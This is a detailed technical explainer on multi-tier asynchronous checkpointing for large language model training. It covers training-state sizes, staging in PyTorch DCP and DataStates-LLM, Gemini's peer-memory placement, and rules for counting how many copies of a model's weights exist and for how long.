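# Multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing: where copies of a model's training state are kept, and for how long

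## What does a training checkpoint contain, and why is it kept in several places?

Training a large language model takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. The GPUs work in lockstep, so when one fails, the whole job usually stops. To avoid starting over, the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which records everything the job needs to resume from that moment. After a failure, the operators replace whatever broke, load the latest checkpoint and continue training.

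The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training and write the training state to a shared file system. Many large jobs now copy it in the background while the GPUs keep computing, and store copies in the machine's own memory, the memory of other machines in the job, local disks, and storage outside the cluster. This is called multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing. "Asynchronous" refers to the background copying, and a tier is a type of storage with its own speed and chance of surviving a failure. Every copy contains some or all of the model's weights, which a developer may want to keep secret, so the number and location of the copies affect security as well as reliability.

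### The training state

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step the job runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. A program called the optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam (or its variant AdamW), keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. A checkpoint needs these averages, called moments, as well as the weights. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, warn that leaving the moments out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

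Most large jobs also use mixed precision. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so the heavy computation runs on 16-bit weights. But an update is often so small relative to the weight that a 16-bit number has too few digits to record the change. The optimizer therefore applies its updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds the result to get the 16-bit weights for the next step.

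Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, put the memory cost of this arrangement at 16 bytes per parameter, of which 2 are gradients. A checkpoint can omit the gradients, because the next step computes them afresh. That leaves 14 bytes, the figure that Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *TierCheck*. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3 model from Meta, the sum looks like this:

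| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | 405 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's first moment | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's second moment | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

A full training state thus holds two copies of the weights, and either is enough to run the model. The second copy, the 32-bit master weights, is easy to overlook because it can be stored inside the optimizer file, next to the moments, as in the layout Sun and colleagues describe.

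Reported checkpoint sizes are close to the calculated ones. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of 16-bit weights and 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer data for a 7-billion-parameter model, or close to 14 bytes per parameter. The step number, random seeds, configuration and similar items added about 40 MB. MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, lists 5.29 TB for its simulated 405-billion-parameter checkpoint, and *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives the same size for the 2026 version. The benchmark's figures appear to be in binary units; if so, 5.29 TB is about 5.8 decimal terabytes, within 3 percent of the table's figure.

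Some jobs store fewer than 14 bytes per parameter. MaxText's *Emergency checkpointing*, a guide to a Google training library, gives a rule of thumb of 12 bytes, which fits a state of 32-bit weights and two moments with no separate 16-bit copy. The choice of optimizer also affects the size. Muon, a newer optimizer, stores one momentum buffer where Adam stores two, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the very large models that used Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extends a similar one-buffer method to the embedding tables, keeping AdamW only for normalization layers and other small parameters. With one 32-bit buffer instead of two, the state shrinks to about 10 bytes per parameter, or 4.05 TB for the 405-billion-parameter model, including both the 16-bit and 32-bit copies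 of the weights.

### How a job divides the state

No single GPU can hold 5.67 TB, so the job splits the model in two ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several GPUs, usually within one machine. Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers on different machines. The GPUs that together hold one working copy of the model form a data-parallel replica. Data parallelism adds more replicas, each training on its own part of the data, and the replicas combine their gradients at every step so their weights stay identical.

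*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3, describes tensor groups of 8 GPUs and pipelines of 16 stages, so one replica occupies 128 GPUs, or 16 machines with 8 GPUs each. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs. All the counts that follow are for a smaller reference job with the same layout. It trains a model with 405 billion parameters using 8 replicas, which occupy 128 machines and 1,024 GPUs in total.

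Eight identical replicas would each keep their own master weights and moments, which wastes memory. ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer, removes the duplication in stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer state (master weights and moments) across the replicas, so that each keeps an eighth. Stage 2 does the same to the gradients. Stage 3 also splits the 16-bit weights, and the GPUs fetch the missing pieces from each other just before they need them. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, tabulates which part each method replicates and which it splits. For the reference job, that gives the following numbers of complete weight sets in GPU memory:

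| Method | 16-bit weight sets | 32-bit weight sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain data parallelism | 8 | 8 |
| ZeRO stage 1 or 2 | 8 | 1 |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 1 | 1 |

The reference job uses stage 1, so its GPUs hold eight 16-bit sets and one 32-bit set before the software saves anything. Real jobs can fall between the rows. Meta split the optimizer state and gradients but left the 16-bit weights assembled between the forward and backward passes to save communication. Muon needs a whole gradient matrix at once, while ordinary ZeRO cuts matrices up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a hybrid in which extra data-parallel groups repeat the same update once their number exceeds ZeRO's limit. Such a job probably holds more than one 32-bit set.

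The GPUs on one machine of the reference job hold a sixteenth of the 16-bit weights (50.6 GB) and a 128th of the optimizer state (38.0 GB). Seven other machines hold the same weights. To avoid saving duplicates, each of the eight can write an eighth of those weights, about 6.3 GB, along with its own optimizer data. Each machine's shard, the part of the state it saves, is then 44.3 GB.

### What a failure costs

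Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, a checkpointing system from Rice University and Amazon that is unrelated to Google's model of the same name, measure the cost of a failure as wasted time. On average it is

wasted time = checkpoint time + ½ × interval between checkpoints + retrieval time

The formula includes the first term because a checkpoint records the state at the moment the save begins, but the job cannot use it until the save finishes. If a failure happens right after a save finishes, the job loses only the work done during that save, but if it happens just before the next save finishes, the job loses an additional full interval. The average additional loss is half an interval. Retrieval time is the time to load the checkpoint, and the formula excludes the time to find and replace broken hardware.

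Their worked example is MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model. Over a 20 Gbps connection to remote storage (a file system or object store outside the training machines), one save takes 42 minutes. A save cannot begin before the previous one has finished, so the interval is at least 42 minutes too. The average loss is 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes per failure, and that is with the storage link busy all the time. The developers of BLOOM, another large model, saved every three hours; at that interval MT-NLG would lose 174 minutes. (The 42 minutes imply a checkpoint of about 6.3 TB, so this example too counts 12 bytes per parameter.)

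How much this matters depends on how often jobs fail, and estimates for a 1,024-GPU job vary widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours at that size. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, from which Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would run for about 49 hours between failures, about six times as long as the figure in *TrainMover*.

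Epoch AI also calculates the best interval between saves that pause training as the square root of twice the product of the save time and the mean time between failures. Over a 20 Gbps link, each save of the reference job would take 38 minutes. Even at the best interval, pauses and repeated work would add about 16 percent to the training time at the lower failure rate and 40 percent at the higher one. Copying in the background removes most of the pause, but a failure during the long transfer still sends the job back to the previous checkpoint.

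But that link is slow by today's standards. Meta's own storage for Llama 3 sustained 2 TB/s, and StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports the September 2026 results of the main storage benchmark. The last column below assumes that the reference job saves continuously and reads as fast as it writes.

| Remote storage | Write speed | Time to save 5.67 TB | Average wasted time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
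| *Gemini*'s example | 20 Gbps | 38 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Best object store in the 2026 benchmark | 133 GiB/s | 40 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Azure's managed file system | 642 GiB/s | 8 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Best system in the 2026 benchmark | 877 GiB/s | 6 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Meta's storage for Llama 3 | 2 TB/s | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

Remote storage alone is too slow for some jobs but fast enough for others. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's cluster, reports saving checkpoints to a fast distributed file system about every five minutes, with each save finishing in seconds. A developer with similar storage could run the reference job without any other tier and lose a few minutes of training per failure.

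There are still three reasons to use faster tiers for large jobs. The first is contention, because checkpoint writes come in bursts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these bursts as saturating even Meta's storage for short periods. The second is recovery, when every replica has to read its weights back and many machines request the same data. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama 3 job takes about 5 minutes to recover, compared with 2.5 seconds to save. The third is scale. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb of 20 checkpoints between failures. For the reference job at the higher failure rate, that means one every 24 minutes, which is easy. The interval falls to 9.3 minutes for 16,000 GPUs and 1.5 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, where each checkpoint can pause training for no more than 4.4 seconds. SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, sets a stricter target of one save every 30 to 40 seconds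 for 100,000 GPUs.

### The tiers and what each survives

The nearest alternative is host memory, the ordinary memory of a GPU machine, which loses its contents when the machine loses power. Host memory is usually much larger than GPU memory. Wang and colleagues list an Amazon machine with 320 GB of GPU memory and 1,152 GB of host memory, so a 44.3 GB shard would take up about 4 percent of the host memory. They measured roughly 400 Gbps both for copies from GPU to host memory and for the network between machines. At that speed, it takes about a second to copy the shard to the machine's own host memory or to a peer machine, which is another machine in the same job that holds a copy of the shard.

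Memory close to the GPUs is also the first to be lost in a serious fault. Han and colleagues sort failures by how much they destroy. In a software failure, such as a crashed program or malformed data, the hardware still works and host memory keeps its contents. A machine failure takes out one machine and everything in its memory. Faulty GPUs count as machine failures because recovery replaces the component or the machine. A rack failure, such as a power cut or a dead network switch, takes out all the machines in one cabinet.

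| Tier | Software failure | Machine failure | Rack failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own host memory | survives | lost | lost |
| Peer machine's memory | survives | survives | survives only if the peer is in another rack |
| Own local disk | survives | out of reach | out of reach |
| Remote storage | survives | survives | survives |

When a machine leaves a job, the job can no longer reach the shard on that machine's disk, but the shard may still be readable because a disk keeps its data without power. MLCommons treats local drives as a possible first tier but notes that they need a second storage system or extra software to provide full fault tolerance.

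Nearby copies can handle the common failures. GPU faults caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training and software bugs caused 12.9 percent, while power supplies caused only 0.7 percent. Network switches and cables caused 8.4 percent, though Meta's table does not separate faults that cut off a whole rack from smaller ones. Meta's racks hold only two machines each, so losing a rack would remove 2 of the reference job's 128 machines. It would still destroy both copies of a shard if the peer holding the second copy were in the same rack.

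Remote storage is still necessary for larger failures. Epoch AI argues that copies in the cluster's own memory make ordinary hardware failures a negligible limit on training, but it still includes remote checkpoints in case of fires, earthquakes and power outages. Developers also want old checkpoints for reasons unrelated to hardware. Maurya and colleagues mention rolling back after a sudden rise in the training error, merging states from different points in a run, and starting new training from an existing model. These uses require keeping copies for much longer than the few minutes or hours needed for crash recovery.

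### Rules for counting copies

"Number of copies" is ambiguous when each copy lies in pieces on 128 machines. The following rules keep the counts comparable between systems:

- The unit is the complete set: all the shards of one checkpoint taken together, wherever they lie. If every machine keeps its own shard in host memory, that makes one complete set, even though 128 machines hold something.
- The largest share on one machine goes beside the number of sets. It is a 128th in the case just given. A design that puts a whole set on one machine has the same number of sets but lets a thief take everything from a single place.
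- Retention time runs until something overwrites, deletes or destroys the copy. A job may stop using a checkpoint long before that, and the bytes stay readable in the meantime.
- A committed checkpoint, one whose shards the system has completely written and verified, counts separately from one still in progress. Both exist during a save. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a job saves every 100 steps and fails at step 310, before its third checkpoint is complete, so it has to resume from step 200. The unfinished third checkpoint may already contain most of the newer weights.
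- Full states and weights-only copies count separately. A full state contains two weight sets, one in 16 bits and one in 32. A weights-only copy can be much smaller and is often in one piece: Sun and colleagues note that training software typically writes each GPU's optimizer shard to its own file but gathers the weights into a single file, so that people can run the model at any time. For the reference job that file would be 0.81 TB.
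- A differential checkpoint records only what changed since an earlier full checkpoint, its base checkpoint. It counts as a partial copy, because nobody can rebuild the full state from it without the base.

These totals exclude the working weights in GPU memory, which exist whether or not the job saves anything. Suppose the reference job's only saved copy is split into shards, with each machine keeping one in its own host memory, and each new save is written to a second buffer before it replaces the old one. Between saves, the job has one committed full state, which takes up at most 44.3 GB on any machine. During a save, it also has a second state in progress, and the two together take up to 88.6 GB per machine.

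## How is a checkpoint copied out of GPU memory while training continues?

A checkpoint has to record the weights and optimizer data from a single moment, but every training step changes them, and a large checkpoint can take minutes to reach remote storage. The software therefore makes a quick copy first and writes that copy to storage in the background. GPUs training a large model rarely have room for a second copy of its state, so the quick copy usually goes to host memory. This step is called staging, and most of the systems in later sections start with it, including ByteDance's MegaScale and ByteCheckpoint.

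### One save, step by step

PyTorch, an open-source library for training models, normally runs one process (a program with its own memory) for each GPU. When a save begins after a training step, each process first copies its part of the training state to host memory.

Copying to ordinary host memory is slower than necessary because the operating system may move that memory or swap it to disk, so the data has to pass through a small fixed area first. Pinned memory, also called page-locked memory, stays in place, so the GPU can write to it directly. According to PyTorch, using pinned memory halved the staging time. However, pinned memory is slow to allocate, and nothing else on the machine can use it while it is set aside. When staging ends, the job has a staged copy of the state as well as the working copy in GPU memory, which the next training step can now safely change.

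The checkpointing system then serializes the staged data, turning it into a sequence of bytes for a file. Tensors, the arrays of numbers in which PyTorch stores weights, are usually in that form already, but dictionaries, random seeds and other Python objects have to be converted. According to Maurya and colleagues, PyTorch's torch.save function treats all of them alike and makes needless copies of the tensors. They found that serialization took about 22 percent of the time of a torch.save call, almost regardless of the tensor's size. The extra copies are temporary, and writing one tensor at a time keeps them small.

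A background thread or process then writes the staged copy to storage, which is usually the slowest step. The staged copy has to stay in host memory until all of it has been written, and until then the copy in storage is incomplete. Ordinary file writes can also take up host memory by leaving recently written data in the operating system's file cache.

Once every process has finished writing, one of them records that the checkpoint is complete. This is the commit, and a restarted job cannot use the checkpoint without it.

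| Step | Copies outside GPU memory | What frees them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staging | A growing copy in host memory | Nothing yet |
| Serialization | The staged copy and small temporary pieces | Writing a piece frees that piece |
| Background write | The staged copy and an uncommitted copy in storage | Nothing until the write finishes |
| After the commit | A committed copy in storage, and the staged copy if the job keeps its buffer | Staged copy: releasing the buffer or overwriting it with the next save. Stored copy: deletion |

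After a program releases memory, the old bytes normally stay there until the machine reuses that memory. Other ordinary programs cannot read them, but someone with full control of the machine might be able to.

### CheckFreq and TorchSnapshot

CheckFreq, published in 2021, divided each save into a quick copy and a slow background write, which let it save as often as every few training steps. It was built for models that fit on one GPU, where the whole state can go into a single file. In a large job, each GPU has many separate pieces to save, and according to Maurya and colleagues, the method then loses much of its benefit. If a GPU holds two layers and a slice of the optimizer state, for example, the software copies the first layer to host memory and writes it out, does the same with the second layer, and then copies the optimizer slice. Only the final write overlaps with training, and the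 earlier steps hold training up, sometimes for longer than an ordinary save that pauses training throughout.

TorchSnapshot, from the PyTorch team, copies all the pieces to host memory before writing them in the background with several threads. It also splits large tensors into chunks that can move independently. Training still stops during the copy from GPU to host memory, and the chunks produce many small files, which can overload the part of a file system that tracks names and locations. This method is faster than the older one of copying and writing each piece in turn, but it needs enough host memory for everything the GPU saves, rather than for one piece at a time.

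### PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint: one process or all of them

PyTorch now has a library for checkpointing large jobs, PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint (DCP). *[Distributed w/ TorchTitan] Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP* describes the two common ways of saving a model that is spread over many GPUs. One is to gather all the weights and optimizer data in a single process, which writes the full checkpoint. This is simple but slow, because all the data has to cross the network to one machine and leave through that machine's storage connection.

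Gathering also puts a complete set on one machine, though for the largest models only part of the training state will fit. The Amazon machine described earlier has 1,152 GB of host memory, which is too little for the 5.67 TB training state of a 405-billion-parameter model but enough for the model's 0.81 TB of 16-bit weights, which training software often gathers into one file anyway.

The other way is for every process to save its own shard, so that all the machines write at once and none needs to hold the whole model. Loading such a checkpoint on a different number of GPUs used to require knowing exactly how the original job had divided the model. DCP solves this with a small metadata file that lists where each piece of each tensor is in the saved files. A later job can use this file to fetch only the pieces it needs or to put the whole model back together.

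DCP makes a plan before it writes anything. Each process lists the data it has, and a coordinating process collects the lists, removes duplicates and assigns each process the data to write. Each process then writes at least one file and notifies the coordinator when it finishes. The coordinator commits the checkpoint by writing the metadata file and marking the checkpoint as successful. If the job crashed before the commit, the files already written would stay in storage until someone removed them.

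### How async_save works

The function async_save runs this procedure in the background. The July 2026 version of PyTorch's documentation, *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), still labels the function experimental. A job can use it in three ways, which differ in how long training stops and what happens to the staged copy.

| Way of using async_save | When training stops | Staging buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
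| Plain | During staging | New for each save, released afterwards |
| With a kept pinned buffer | During staging, which is faster | One buffer, overwritten by each save |
| With background staging | Only if staging is unfinished at the next optimizer step | Kept until the job closes the stager |

In the simplest method, async_save copies the state to host memory, returns control to the training loop and writes the copy to storage in a separate thread. It also gives the job a "future", an object that shows whether the background work has finished. *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, a tutorial by Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), advises most users to wait for one save to finish before starting another, because each unfinished save keeps its own copy in host memory, which can fill up.

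A job can speed up staging by keeping a pinned buffer between saves. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.staging* creates this buffer at the first save and overwrites it with each later checkpoint. The tutorial lists the permanent use of memory as the main drawback. The buffer also adds a copy of the weights to count, because the latest saved weights stay readable in host memory until the next save replaces them, even though the job no longer needs them.

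PyTorch 2.9 added the third way, in which a component called DefaultStager also does the staging in the background. Only the optimizer step changes the weights and the optimizer data, so the copying can safely continue during the main computation of the next training step, as long as it finishes before the optimizer runs. In this mode, async_save returns two signals, one for the end of staging and one for the end of the upload. In the example by Pasqualin and colleagues, the training loop waits for the first signal just before the optimizer step and for the second before the next save. Without the first wait, the checkpoint could mix old and new weights.

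The stager keeps its buffers until it is closed. In September 2025, PyTorch still told users to close every stager themselves after the last save. Release 2.14 automatically closes the stagers that async_save creates, but users are still responsible for closing any they supply. The tutorial's example supplies a new DefaultStager for every save and never closes one. In a job that copied this example, how long the staged weights stayed in memory would depend on when Python cleaned up the discarded stagers.

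DCP can also stage more data than it writes, because it removes duplicates during planning, which happens after staging. If eight replicas all pass the same weights to async_save, DCP copies the weights into host memory eight times but writes them to storage once. This is consistent with the tutorial's estimate that the extra host memory equals the checkpoint size per process times the number of processes. A job can avoid the duplicates by having only one group of GPUs call the save function. PyTorch recommends this for one form of hybrid sharding, in which several groups of GPUs each hold a complete copy of the model.

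### What the pauses and the background work cost

Saving in the background removed most of the pause in PyTorch's own tests. PyTorch reports that in an early test with IBM on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average pause fell from 148.8 seconds to 6.3. Pasqualin and colleagues later trained Llama 3 8B on 64 H100 GPUs and saved every 100 steps, or about every 270 seconds. Without background saving, each checkpoint paused training for nearly 50 seconds. With async_save the pause was less than half a second, but the next ten steps together took about 2.2 seconds longer than usual.

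The delay comes from the standard Python interpreter's global lock, which lets only one thread run Python code at a time. The training loop needs Python to send work to the GPUs, so it has to wait whenever a background saving thread holds the lock. A separate process avoids this conflict because it has its own interpreter and lock. In the same test, a prototype with background staging and a separate process cut the total delay to training to less than half a second. The training and saving processes can share the staged copy if it is in shared memory. Otherwise, passing the data between them can create more copies.

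Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025), in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention*, tested the process-based method on 1,856 H200 GPUs with Llama 3 70B. They also stored the save plan, which rarely changes between checkpoints, so that the processes did not have to exchange it each time. Staging stopped training for only 0.78 seconds. The changes cut the background work from about 436 seconds to 67. Before them, training ran at less than half speed during this work. Afterwards, it still slowed by almost half at the worst point. The first save did not benefit, because the job had to start the new process and had no stored plan yet.

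That run used hybrid sharding, so each group of GPUs held a complete copy of the training state. If every group took part in the save, as the team's account of the planning step suggests, host memory held several complete copies for those 67 seconds while the job wrote only one.

A shorter pause does not necessarily mean that the staged copy disappears sooner. PyTorch and Google trained Llama 3 405B on 432 H200 GPUs and added the improvements one after another:

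| Set-up | Training time lost per save | Time until the save finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic async_save | 18.5 seconds | about 126 seconds |
| With stored plans and metadata | 5.5 seconds | about 135 seconds |
| With a separate process and pinned memory as well | 1.5 seconds | about 135 seconds |

The delay to training fell by a factor of twelve, though the whole save took slightly longer. The staged data has to remain available for most of the save. If such a job saved every ten minutes and released its buffer after each save, the buffer would hold the staged copy for a little over a fifth of the training time. If the job kept the buffer between saves, the copy would stay there throughout training.

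NVIDIA's tool for background saving uses a separate process that, according to the *Usage guide*, runs for the length of the job, receives references to the tensors in GPU memory, and copies the tensors to host memory itself. The staged copy therefore belongs to this process, not the training process. NVIDIA tells users to have their job scheduler shut the process down at the end of the job, and lists as a change for the next release that it will shut down automatically when the main process does. Until then, a training process that crashes could leave its saving process running, with staged weights still in memory.

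### DCP's defaults and old checkpoints

Most of these improvements are off unless the user asks for them. By default, async_save uses a thread instead of a process and does not use stored plans or keep the pinned buffer. A DefaultStager created by the user has pinned memory, shared memory and background copying switched on, but one created by async_save has all three switched off. So a job that calls async_save with default settings has the longest pauses, because it waits during staging, and the fewest lasting copies in host memory, because it releases its buffer after each save.

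None of DCP's documented functions for saving, staging or writing deletes an earlier checkpoint after a later one succeeds. The standard file writer overwrites files if a job saves to the same place again, but PyTorch's examples give each step its own directory, so every complete checkpoint stays until the training program, the storage system or an administrator removes it. Products built on async_save, such as Amazon's, need their own rules for deleting old checkpoints.

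### DataStates-LLM: copying until the optimizer step

DataStates-LLM, from Argonne National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology, is designed around the part of each training step when the weights do not change. This part covers the forward pass, which runs the data through the model, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Maurya and colleagues measured models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that these two passes take up most of the step.

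A save can therefore begin right after an optimizer step, and the next forward pass can begin at the same moment. The copying also uses different hardware from the training. GPUs have a separate engine for copying to host memory, and the data travels over the link between GPU and host, while the GPUs exchange training data with one another over other connections. Training has to wait only if the copy is unfinished when the next optimizer step is due:

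waiting time = staging time − time for the forward and backward passes, or zero if the passes take longer

On Argonne's Polaris supercomputer, each GPU had 10 to 15 GB to save and could send up to 25 GB per second to pinned memory. At that speed, the copy takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. In the test with Llama 3 8B on other hardware, a training step took about 2.7 seconds, so a copy of this length would easily fit within one step.

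DataStates-LLM stages the data in a fixed-size buffer that it allocates and pins once, at the start. This avoids repeated memory allocation, which slowed both training and saving in the 2024 experiments when a comparison method modeled on CheckFreq and similar systems allocated new memory for every piece it saved. The user chooses the buffer's size, which is the only setting DataStates-LLM requires.

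The buffer is circular, so the software adds new data after the old and returns to the beginning when it reaches the end. It can overwrite data only after writing it to storage. If the buffer is full, the next save has to wait. This can happen when a job saves very often, because copying into host memory is faster than writing to storage. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that such a job would also need another technique, such as compression.

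Reusable space still contains the old data, which matters for the count. Neither paper describes erasing it. If a machine has an 80 GB buffer and saves 50 GB each time, then after the second save the buffer would contain the newest 50 GB and 30 GB of the previous 50 GB checkpoint.

DataStates-LLM also differs from DCP in how it handles duplicates. It works inside DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, which divides the files among the replicas before the save begins. When Maurya and colleagues raised the number of replicas of a 13-billion-parameter model from 1 to 16, each GPU's part of the checkpoint fell from 10.4 GB to 650 MB, so the GPUs together still staged only one complete set.

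The 2024 version also commits the checkpoint in the background, in two phases. The GPUs first confirm that they have written all their files. The system marks the checkpoint valid only after every GPU has confirmed.

### State providers and the 2026 version

The first version moved large tensors efficiently but still prepared the rest of the state in advance. The 2026 version adds state providers, components that each read one kind of data. A provider for tensors points to the existing bytes instead of copying them, while a provider for Python objects has to serialize them first. Each provider passes on its data in chunks, so the part of the system that moves the data does not need to interpret the chunks' contents.

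This lets the system start with the large tensors and serialize the small objects in the meantime. Because it knows each tensor's size in advance, it can reserve the right place in the file. The serialized objects follow the tensors, and an index at the end of the file records where everything is. The 2026 version also bypasses the operating system's file cache when it writes, which removes one place where a temporary copy could remain.

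The timings for one GPU's part of a 7-billion-parameter model show where the gains come from:

| Operation | DeepSpeed's default | TorchSnapshot | DataStates-LLM, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata and serialization | 3.9 s | 0.026 s | 0.016 s |
| GPU to host memory | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Host memory to file | 16.1 s | 11.5 s | 3.8 s |

TorchSnapshot had already removed nearly all of the serialization time. The largest remaining difference between it and DataStates-LLM is in writing the files, which DataStates-LLM did three times as fast. The job also needs the staged copy for a shorter time here, unlike in PyTorch's test with the 405-billion-parameter model.

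### The Polaris experiments

Maurya and colleagues tested the 2026 version on up to 256 A100 GPUs (64 Polaris machines with four each). They compared it with their own 2024 version, TorchSnapshot, and DeepSpeed's default method, which pauses training for the whole save. The models, mostly from the Llama family, had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every method could use 80 GB of pinned memory per machine, enough for about one checkpoint, and wrote to the same shared file system.

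The main results are checkpointing throughput 3 to 4.2 times that of the earlier systems and training time shorter by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Throughput here means the size of the checkpoint divided by the time training had to wait. A fourfold gain therefore means that training waited a quarter as long, but the data may not have reached storage four times as fast.

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, ran on 80 GPUs, while the largest runs, on 256 GPUs, used 16 replicas of the 13-billion-parameter model. I would treat the two ranges as approximate, because both papers give the same ones in their conclusions even though the newer paper uses a stronger set of systems for comparison. In its individual experiments, throughput varied more widely, from 2 to 10 times that of DeepSpeed and TorchSnapshot and from 1.2 to 7 times that of the 2024 version.

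Most of the experiments ran for only 15 training steps and saved after every one. This is a hard test for a checkpointing system, but few jobs save so often. In a 50-step run, DataStates-LLM's advantage in total training time fell to 11 percent in the setting most favorable to the other methods. In the same run, DataStates-LLM took 195 seconds when it saved every second step, while TorchSnapshot took 208 seconds when it saved only every tenth.

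Neither paper tested DCP's async_save. The 2026 experiments used PyTorch 2.5.1, which predates DefaultStager. DCP can now also copy during the forward and backward passes, so the published results do not show how much faster DataStates-LLM would be than a current PyTorch job with all the options enabled.

### Counting rules

Four quantities determine how many copies these methods leave:

- *r* is the number of processes that pass the same piece of the training state to DCP.
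- *u* is the number of saves that have started but not finished.
- *B* is the size of the DataStates-LLM buffers on one machine.
- *S* is the size of that machine's shard.

| Method | Sets in host memory during a save | Sets in host memory between saves | Sets in storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering in one process | 1, all on one machine | 0 if the job releases the memory | 1 more after each save |
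| DCP, buffer released | *r* × *u* | 0 | 1 more after each save |
| DCP, buffer kept | *r* | *r* | 1 more after each save |
| DataStates-LLM | up to *B* / *S* | up to *B* / *S* | 1 more after each save |

The value of *r* can differ between parts of the state. Under ZeRO stage 1, if all replicas take part in the save, *r* is the number of replicas for the 16-bit weights and 1 for the 32-bit master weights. For DataStates-LLM, a result of 1.6 means one complete set from the latest save and up to 60 percent of an older one. The storage column assumes that each save goes to a new location and that nothing outside these systems deletes old saves. During a save, storage also contains *u* uncommitted sets, each anywhere from empty to complete.

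## How does Gemini keep checkpoints in the memory of other machines?

Gemini, a 2023 system from Rice University and Amazon (not Google's model), keeps each machine's checkpoint shard in that machine's host memory and copies it to the host memory of peer machines, so the checkpoint can survive the loss of a machine. It sends these copies over the fast network that the GPUs use for training. After most failures, the job can restart from memory without reading from remote storage.

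Gemini keeps *m* copies of each shard, including the one in the machine's own host memory. The experiments used *m* = 2, so each shard was on its own machine and one peer. Erasure coding is an alternative to whole copies that stores smaller check data from which a lost shard can be recalculated. Wang and colleagues reject it in their slides on the system because it would require too much computation and host memory is not scarce.

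### Where the copies go

There are two simple ways to choose the peers. Group placement divides the machines into groups of *m*, and each machine stores the shards of its whole group. Ring placement arranges the machines in a circle, and each sends its shard to the next *m* − 1 machines. Both use the same amount of memory and network traffic. With four machines and two copies, they look like this:

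| Machine | Shards in its memory, group placement | Shards in its memory, ring placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

Six different pairs of machines could fail at the same time. Under group placement, the job loses both copies of a shard only if machines 1 and 2 or machines 3 and 4 fail together. Under ring placement, it loses both copies if any two neighbors fail together, which is true of four of the six pairs.

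Wang and colleagues prove that group placement is the best possible placement whenever *m* divides the number of machines, *N*. Each shard is stored on a set of *m* machines, and the job cannot recover from memory if all the machines in any one set fail. The best placement therefore has as few different sets as possible. Every machine keeps its own shard and so belongs to at least one set, which means there must be at least *N*/*m* sets. Group placement uses exactly that many, while a ring normally uses *N*. The proof covers only exactly *m* simultaneous failures, on the grounds that failures of more machines are much rarer.

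When *m* does not divide *N*, Gemini uses mixed placement, which forms ordinary groups for most of the machines and a ring for the rest. With five machines and two copies, machines 1 and 2 form a group and machines 3, 4 and 5 form a ring, so four of the ten pairs are fatal. Two groups of two, with machine 5 sending its copy to machine 4, would have only three fatal pairs, but machine 4 would have to receive two shards, which would slow down the save. Mixed placement keeps the traffic even, and its recovery probability is at most (2*m* − 3) / C(*N*, *m*) below the best possible, where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* machines from *N*. For two copies on 129 machines, that limit is about 0.01 percentage points.

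### The chance of recovering from memory

The job can always recover from memory if fewer than *m* machines fail at once. If *k* machines fail, and *k* is at least *m*, the probability under group placement is

P = 1 − (*N*/*m*) × C(*N* − *m*, *k* − *m*) / C(*N*, *k*)

The fraction is the share of combinations of *k* failed machines that include a complete group. The formula is exact when *k* is less than 2*m*. Otherwise, it counts some combinations more than once, so the true probability is at least as high as the result.

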